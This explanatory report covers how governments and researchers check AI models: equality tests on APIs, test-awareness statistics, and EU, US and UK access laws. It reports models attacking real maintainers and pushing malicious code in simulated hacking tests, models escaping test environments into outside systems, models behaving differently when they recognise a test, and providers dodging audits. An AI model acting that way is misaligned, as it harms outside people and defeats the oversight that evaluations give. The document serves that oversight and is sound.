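In April 2025 Meta announced an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and cited its high rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Meta's entry ranked second, but it was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, with different weights from the model Meta had published. When the organisers added the published version, it ranked about 32nd.

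Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the organisers said the company should have been clearer. They then tightened their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. Selecting the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if every vote is honest. If 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The Arena's organisers disputed some of the paper's findings. The paper suggested that some of the Arena's problems may have grown gradually through successive design choices and concessions to certain large providers.

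The organisers could correct the ranking because they could obtain the released model without Meta's help. With a closed model, they would have had to trust that an ordinary account gave them the advertised model.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check the label. Many companies sell access to open-weight models through their own APIs, and an auditor can compare their answers with those of the published weights. A single mismatch proves nothing, because the server normally picks each text fragment partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of answers:

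1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, such as the opening words of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from the published weights, with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the API's answers, pairs within the reference answers, and pairs with one answer from each.
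5. Calculate the distance between the two sets, then work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is:

distance = similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose the API's answers match each other at 34% of positions, the reference answers match each other at 30%, and answers from different sets match at 29%. The distance is 0.34 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. The auditor then draws two sets of answers from the published weights, measures the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only five comparisons give a distance of 0.06 or more, the API is probably serving something different.

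In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test was much less likely to detect the mildest compression, from 32 bits to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after as few as 42 training steps.

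In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a company's version of one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected. Some of the 11 deviated as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The companies may have compressed the models to save money or made mistakes in running them, so they were not necessarily cheating. But only two of the nine had disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. The other 20 endpoints may have been altered too, because passing the test did not rule that out. To avoid false alarms, Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, which reduced the test's power. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose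 endpoints all passed. The paper disclosed this and stated that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Later work and ways to cheat

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The answers that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's differed from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. A dishonest service could still pass the test, because it covers only the prompts the auditor tries.

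With a closed model, the official API is the reference. An auditor can use it to catch a dishonest reseller, but needs another reference, such as answers saved from an earlier date, to check the developer.

A dishonest provider could also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model, or mix genuine and substitute answers at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder for providers to detect because it needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The auditor collects many answers to each prompt from the genuine model, scores all the answers and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, about a tenth of the API's answers should rank in the top tenth, so if three tenths do, the models probably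 differ.

Mixing makes detection slower but not impossible. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an auditor needs:

queries = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of queries that go to the substitute, q is the chance that an answer from the substitute is recognisable, and δ is the risk of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk needs about 150 queries if the provider diverts 10% of them and one substitute answer in five is recognisable. If the provider diverts 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500. The same work found no general law for compression, because how easily an auditor can detect it depends on the model and the prompts.

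### What counts as a sample of a model

An inspector takes tablets from several batches because batches differ, but copies of a model's weights are identical. If a company runs the same file on 10,000 servers with the same settings, testing a second server adds no information. The model's outputs vary because the inputs vary and because text fragments are chosen with some randomness, so a tester who wants to sample the model's behaviour has to sample the ways it is used.

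A tester who finds no failures can still estimate how common failures might be. If a model fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that applies to an inspector's tablets. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

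If a series of tests produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, which would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
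|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tests have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to a thousand.

Test conversations also have to resemble real use. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 short conversations without a failure, but 10% of real uses are long tasks in which the model fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million, which is above the upper limit of 3,000 calculated from the test. More short conversations without a failure would lower the calculated limit and make it more misleading.

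The form of a test can also affect its result. In their simulated repeats of UK AISI's July exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its task. Each suggested that the maintainer it was attacking was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, the model usually gave the right answer when asked about an attack, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped all but three of 25 attacks. A safety test made up of questions would have made the model seem much safer than its conduct showed it to be.

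The rule of three can't be used to estimate the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker who finds one reliable jailbreak can use it repeatedly.

### Models that recognise a test

Test inputs can closely resemble real use and still contain clues that they are part of a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at noticing such clues. This made it harder to tell whether the model would behave as well outside the tests.

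Newer models have continued the trend. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where a reliable result matters most.

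Anthropic has also looked in its models' internals for signs that this awareness affects what they do. By this measure, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29%, which counts transcripts in which the model only considered the possibility that it was being tested. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had not reported how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

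*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described a way to produce test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But a method that worked in April 2026 may not work on later models, so testers have to keep checking whether models can tell the difference.

### Why did newer models behave better?

On 23 October 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July tests. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagreed about why.

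In its part of the work, UK AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. An AI system simulated the outside world, so the models could not harm anyone. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when a model did not try, looked for the reason.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
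|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The list also shows that UK AISI had Mythos 5.1 by October, with the filters against hacking switched off. Anthropic had released the model without giving it to the institute first.

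The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong.

Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models recognised the test much more often on both measures.

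For test awareness alone to explain the fall in the attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, the newer model would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. This rough calculation assumes that it never attacks when it recognises a test, and attacks as often as Mythos 5 did when it doesn't. That is a very high rate of recognition, so better training probably accounts for some of the improvement. It is still possible, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

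To tell the explanations apart, researchers could suppress the internal signals linked to suspicion of a test and rerun the scenarios. They would need access to the model's internals, which Anthropic would have to provide for a closed model. They could also look for the same behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

Awareness can distort results in the other direction too. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports UK AISI's finding, made before the model's release, that it attacked more often than older OpenAI models. The model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet, so its rate of 32% may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. In July,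 Mythos 5 had reasoned that way about a real person.

### What an unannounced purchase can hide

Buying access anonymously can hide a test from the developer, but the model may still identify the test from the prompt. For example, the prompt might describe a fictional company with an obvious secret and an easy way to steal it.

Using an ordinary account removes some clues that the model is being tested. The model gets the same system prompt and tools as it does with other customers, and the tester can use it for realistic work over several days. Realistic tests of dangerous behaviour are harder to arrange, because a simulated network may look artificial and a real one puts other people at risk.

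### Fingerprints, version logs and repeat tests

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. If two laboratories download an open-weight model and their fingerprints match, they can be confident that they are testing the same weights.

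For a closed model, the developer could give the evaluator a fingerprint of the weights file at the time of the test, and an inspector could later recalculate it from the file in use. The developer could not then replace the weights and present the new file as the tested one. However, a matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the company's servers used it to answer a customer. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular answer came from a particular model, but they need the provider's cooperation and were far too slow for language models when Gao and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. One system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

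A fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the system prompt, the tools and the filters, and it changes completely whether the weights have undergone harmless compression or dangerous retraining. A version log could fill these gaps. The developer would give every configuration an identifier and record what changed and when. Developers already offer business customers some dated versions of their models, but consumer apps may change without such a label. The log's weakness is that the developer writes it. Seven out of nine hosting companies stayed silent in 2024, which suggests that voluntary entries would be incomplete, although some of the seven may have had nothing to disclose.

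An institute could check the log by repeating tests through ordinary accounts. During early access, it could save the model's answers to a few dozen harmless prompts, preferably from the configuration meant for release. After the release, it could buy accounts under other names, put the same prompts to the public version and run an equality test on the two sets of answers. It could repeat this every week at little cost. The prompts should look like normal requests, so that the provider can't easily single them out, and should avoid subjects that trigger a filter or send the request to another model.

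A difference would mean that the institute's earlier results might no longer apply. It would not show whether the model had become more dangerous, since a new system prompt or a harmless update could also cause a difference. If the log had an entry explaining the change, the institute could use it to decide which of its longer tests to run again. If there was no entry, the institute could ask the developer what had happened, but under a voluntary agreement it might not get an answer.

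## Can the law replace permission with a right of access?

In the European Union, the law has partly replaced permission with a right of access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its weights, and to fine a developer that refuses. By early December it had publicly used only its power to request information, and lawyers doubted that the law covered models still in testing. Recent state laws in the US make developers publish documents, report incidents or undergo audits. Britain still relies on voluntary agreements.

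### Buying a product under a cover identity

EU inspectors could buy products secretly long before the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs checks on manufactured goods such as toys and electrical equipment, but not food or medicines, which have their own rules. Public bodies in each member state, called market surveillance authorities, check whether products on sale obey EU law.

Article 14 of the regulation lists the powers that every such authority must have. One is to "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer them. An inspector can order a toy online under an invented name, so that the seller can't send a better one, and then take it apart. Authorities can also enter business premises unannounced, demand technical documents, and ban or recall a product. They can demand access to a product's embedded software if they need it to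 judge whether the product complies.

Companies have some protection. A member state can require its authority to get a court's approval before using a power. A company also normally has at least ten working days to comment before the authority takes a measure against it, such as a sales ban. If the product breaks the rules, however, a member state can let the authority charge the company for the testing.

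### From toys to chatbots

Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to every AI system the Act covers by counting those systems as products under the 2019 regulation. Authorities may also inspect and take samples remotely, which suits products that customers use over the internet. An official could open an account under an invented name and test a chatbot as an ordinary customer.

A statutory power to reverse-engineer the sample gives the official a better legal position than a private researcher, because a company would find it hard to invoke its terms of service against an authority with that power. But the official would still have only an ordinary account, with the filters on and no access to the weights.

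Authorities can go further with high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products. The provider has to give them full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as they need it for their work. They can also get the source code if they give reasons and meet two conditions:

- They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
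- They have exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documents allow, or those checks have proved insufficient.

An authority that suspects a recruitment system of marking women down would first study the provider's records and run its own tests. It could ask for the source code if the records were incomplete and the tests gave conflicting results, but not if the records settled the question. The code might not explain much, because a neural network's learned behaviour is in its weights. Article 74 does not mention weights, and the Commission's rules for general-purpose models list weights and source code separately, so a right to one may not include the other.

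The EU has postponed most of the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on euaiact.com. Until then, an authority can take a sample but has few high-risk rules to test it against.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these requirements, also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the AI Act. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which appears to include ChatGPT. The office has all the powers in Article 14, including the power to make purchases under a cover identity, and can use them before it opens an investigation. It can also order a company to give access to a system and explain it. During an inspection, its officials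 can copy records, question staff and seal premises in the EU.

If a company resists, the office can impose daily penalties. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, according to the euaiact.com guide. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day.

### The procedure for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the models underneath these products. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers. A full evaluation could go through these steps:

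1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The company remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it.
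3. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
4. The Commission requests access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.
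5. If the company does not provide access, whether intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply instead. A company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

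Article 92 does not specify how deep the access should go. The Commission settled this in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access can include everything that the company's own employees have.

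The regulation also deals with several of the ways in which a developer can influence a test:

| Possible problem | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| The developer records the test questions | Require it to switch off logging, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
| The connection is too slow for a thorough test | Set minimum speed and capacity |
| The developer delays | Set a deadline for access |
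| Filters or other limits distort the results | Insist on access without constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
| The developer prefers a friendly evaluator | Choose the expert itself |

On paper, this is deeper access than the British and American institutes are known to have. It is still not market sampling, because the Commission tells the company about the evaluation and the reasons for it when requesting access. A dishonest company could supply a different version from the one its customers use. The AI Office could check for this by buying an ordinary account on the company's own chatbot under a cover identity and comparing the answers. The rules for systems allow covert purchases, although the rules for models do not mention them.

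When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts the expert has had with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. These factors don't automatically exclude anyone, but they could count against experienced evaluators. METR, for example, has people working inside Anthropic. The company under evaluation can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but the Commission decides.

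### How the Commission has used its powers

By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. She described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

Two companies received closer attention because of incidents they had disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the models were looking for solutions to the benchmark they were taking. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during hacking tests.

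Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents.

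On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any use of Article 92 to demand access to a model, so nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how well compulsory testing works.

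### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The planned investigations may depend on the wording of Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Both incidents happened during tests, so on this view the Act did not govern how the companies contained their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

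The wording supports the lawyers if a model has never been on the market. Testing is an ordinary part of development, and lawmakers had a reason to exempt it. A company that had to meet every rule before each experiment would run fewer of them, including safety tests.

But Recital 97, an explanatory passage quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024), describes the exemption as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a company that also used an unreleased model to write its commercial software might not qualify. Under the recital, the company must also comply with the Act once it puts the model on the market. The exemption does not cover a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it.

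The Commission may also have an argument that works even if the escaped model is not covered. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess dangers that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company sells one powerful model in the EU and its tests of that model's successor go wrong, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks of the model it sells. This argument seems easier to defend than a claim to regulate every experiment, though the connection would be weak if the two models had little in common.

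Even if the AI Office won this argument and established that a company had assessed its risks badly, it would still have no legal right to test the company's next model until the company put that model on the market.

### What American laws compel

US states have focused on what developers must disclose. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

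| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and limit serious risks. Once the framework is public, outsiders can compare what the developer does with what it promised. The state learns about failures from incident reports, but only after they happen and only if the developer has noticed them. When Anthropic first searched its hacking tests for break-ins, it missed one of four, and a reporting deadline would not have helped the company find it.

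Illinois comes closest to compulsory testing, and Morrison Foerster describes its audit requirement as the first in any state. The requirement's value will depend on what auditors may examine and who appoints them. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits could have the same conflict of interest as the pollution audits in Gujarat. Auditors also might not need to run the model to check that a company follows its framework.

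None of these duties gives a public laboratory a model to test. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $15 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

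On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article gave no deadline, penalty or legal basis, so it is hard to say how binding the requirement is. The announcement was nevertheless a change for an administration that had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. CAISI's access to unreleased models still depends on agreements.

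### The British debate

British ministers have kept legislation as an option while defending the voluntary system. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that a law could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August he told Reuters that UK AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same access. Sandle reported that the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed. Narayan said he cared more about results than the mechanism.

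A few weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. According to Butcher, Anthropic restricted the model because the White House had told US companies to stop sharing their latest models with British testers. These events weakened the argument that Britain already had access and so did not need a law.

In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but the government had not agreed to one by December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.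 An international agreement could cover American and Chinese developers that would be hard to control through British law, but it could take years and might not be binding.

The government has also planned a narrower change. According to Butcher, Narayan was due in October to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The rules would apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and would not give UK AISI access to models.

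A testing law would have to define what a developer must hand over. eWeek points out that a test could cover the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The difference was clear in UK AISI's July exercise, where agents with open internet access acted against real people. If a law required access only to "the model", a company could comply by supplying a bare API connection and withholding the tools that make the model dangerous. The EU's implementing regulation reduces this problem by letting the Commission specify the access it needs in each case.

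### Models that have not been released

Legal powers over products already on the market take effect too late to prevent harm from a model's first days of use. Officials who demand access on the day of release may need weeks to finish their tests, and criminals may find the same weaknesses first.

The AI Act relies mainly on developers to assess their own models. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* states that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market, and that testing before release is key to reducing risk. But the Act does not require developers to let the AI Office do the testing. Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can in urgent cases stop a company from making a model available. It needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, so it can't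 use this power to hold back every new model for routine tests.

Lawmakers could go further and make testing a condition of release, as many countries do with vaccine batches. A law might require developers to give a public institute 30 days to test every model above some level of ability. The institute would not need to prove that anything was wrong, and a company that refused could not release the model. This would answer the objection for models that companies want to sell. But it would slow releases, including those of models that help defenders, and the law would need an exception for urgent repairs. It also would not cover models that a developer uses only within its own company.

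### Companies that stay out of the market

A foreign developer can avoid a country's testing rules by not selling there. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act gives the Commission no right of access to a model that the provider keeps out of the EU.

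The Commission faced such a case in the spring of 2026, before it had its new powers. Its officials planned to visit San Francisco in May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June, after the EU had been asking for months.

Keeping a popular model out of the EU is expensive. For example, a developer that earned €20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, would lose €4 billion a year by leaving, far more than it would cost to cooperate with a test. But a developer gives up little by keeping out a restricted model sold to a few dozen American organisations. Developers can therefore most credibly threaten to withhold restricted models, which are the ones governments most want to examine.

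The law may still apply to some models that are not on general sale. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model is already on the EU market, whatever the company calls the version with looser safeguards. It could then ask to test the model without its filters. Anthropic might reply that the two are different products, but the access rules apply to the model, not the product name. No court has ruled on this argument.

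A company may also face conflicting demands from two governments. A British or European law could require it to hand over a model while the US government told it not to. The EU also has to consider American retaliation. Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital platforms, The Next Web reported. A legal right of access would not remove these pressures, but it would make refusing access a legal risk. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI could go along with the White House's request without breaking any British law. If Britain had had such a law, they would have faced legal consequences for refusing the British institute.

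### Whether regulators have the skills

A right to inspect weights is of little use to an office that can't interpret them. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Virkkunen said the EU aimed to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027. The Commission may be unable to make full use of its legal powers for at least some months.

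The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint any of them to an evaluation without a call for applicants, and others can apply to join a standing list. The 2019 product regulation also lets the Commission designate public laboratories as EU testing facilities that work only for public bodies. Such a laboratory could gain experience with many developers' models without depending on any of them to invite it back.

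Recruiting experts is harder than appointing them. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and mostly have other jobs, while a serious hacking evaluation can take a specialist team several weeks. Many people with recent experience of frontier models have worked with a developer, and the Commission must weigh this when judging their independence. The shortage of experts is a good reason to start with a few important models, but a weaker reason to have no right of access, because a voluntary system needs the same experts.

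An inexperienced office could also be careless with what it receives. A copy of the weights on a government server would be a target for foreign spies. The Commission could reduce this danger by testing on the developer's premises, since its rules let it access the hosting infrastructure and do not require it to take the weights away.

### Whether compulsion makes developers less candid

The Commission's planned investigations could discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins themselves, and both may now face fines connected with them. Another developer that has a similar incident might say as little as possible, and its engineers might stop writing down doubts that an official could later read.

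Compulsory reporting is a partial answer because it makes it illegal for a company to hide an incident. California and New York have chosen this approach, and the EU can fine companies for incomplete answers. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can reveal some of what a company leaves out. Fortune reported that the European Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and reserves the right to interview employees during investigations. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments when it sets a fine, which gives companies some reason to cooperate.

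The voluntary system has not guaranteed candour either. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient, so it sent them formal requests. But the office could already impose fines, so the companies may have been more guarded with it than they would have been with UK AISI.

Separating the testers from the officials who impose fines might preserve more of the trust between developers and testers. That trust matters because even a law that makes a company hand over its weights can't make an engineer volunteer a suspicion that nobody has asked about. UK AISI can't punish anyone, and developers have shown it where their safeguards are weak. Parliament could give it a right to test models, limit what it may pass on, and leave penalties to another regulator. Engineers could then discuss an ordinary flaw without starting a case against their employer, though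 the institute would still have to report a serious danger or a refusal to provide access. The AI Office has no such separation, since it both evaluates models and investigates the companies that build them.
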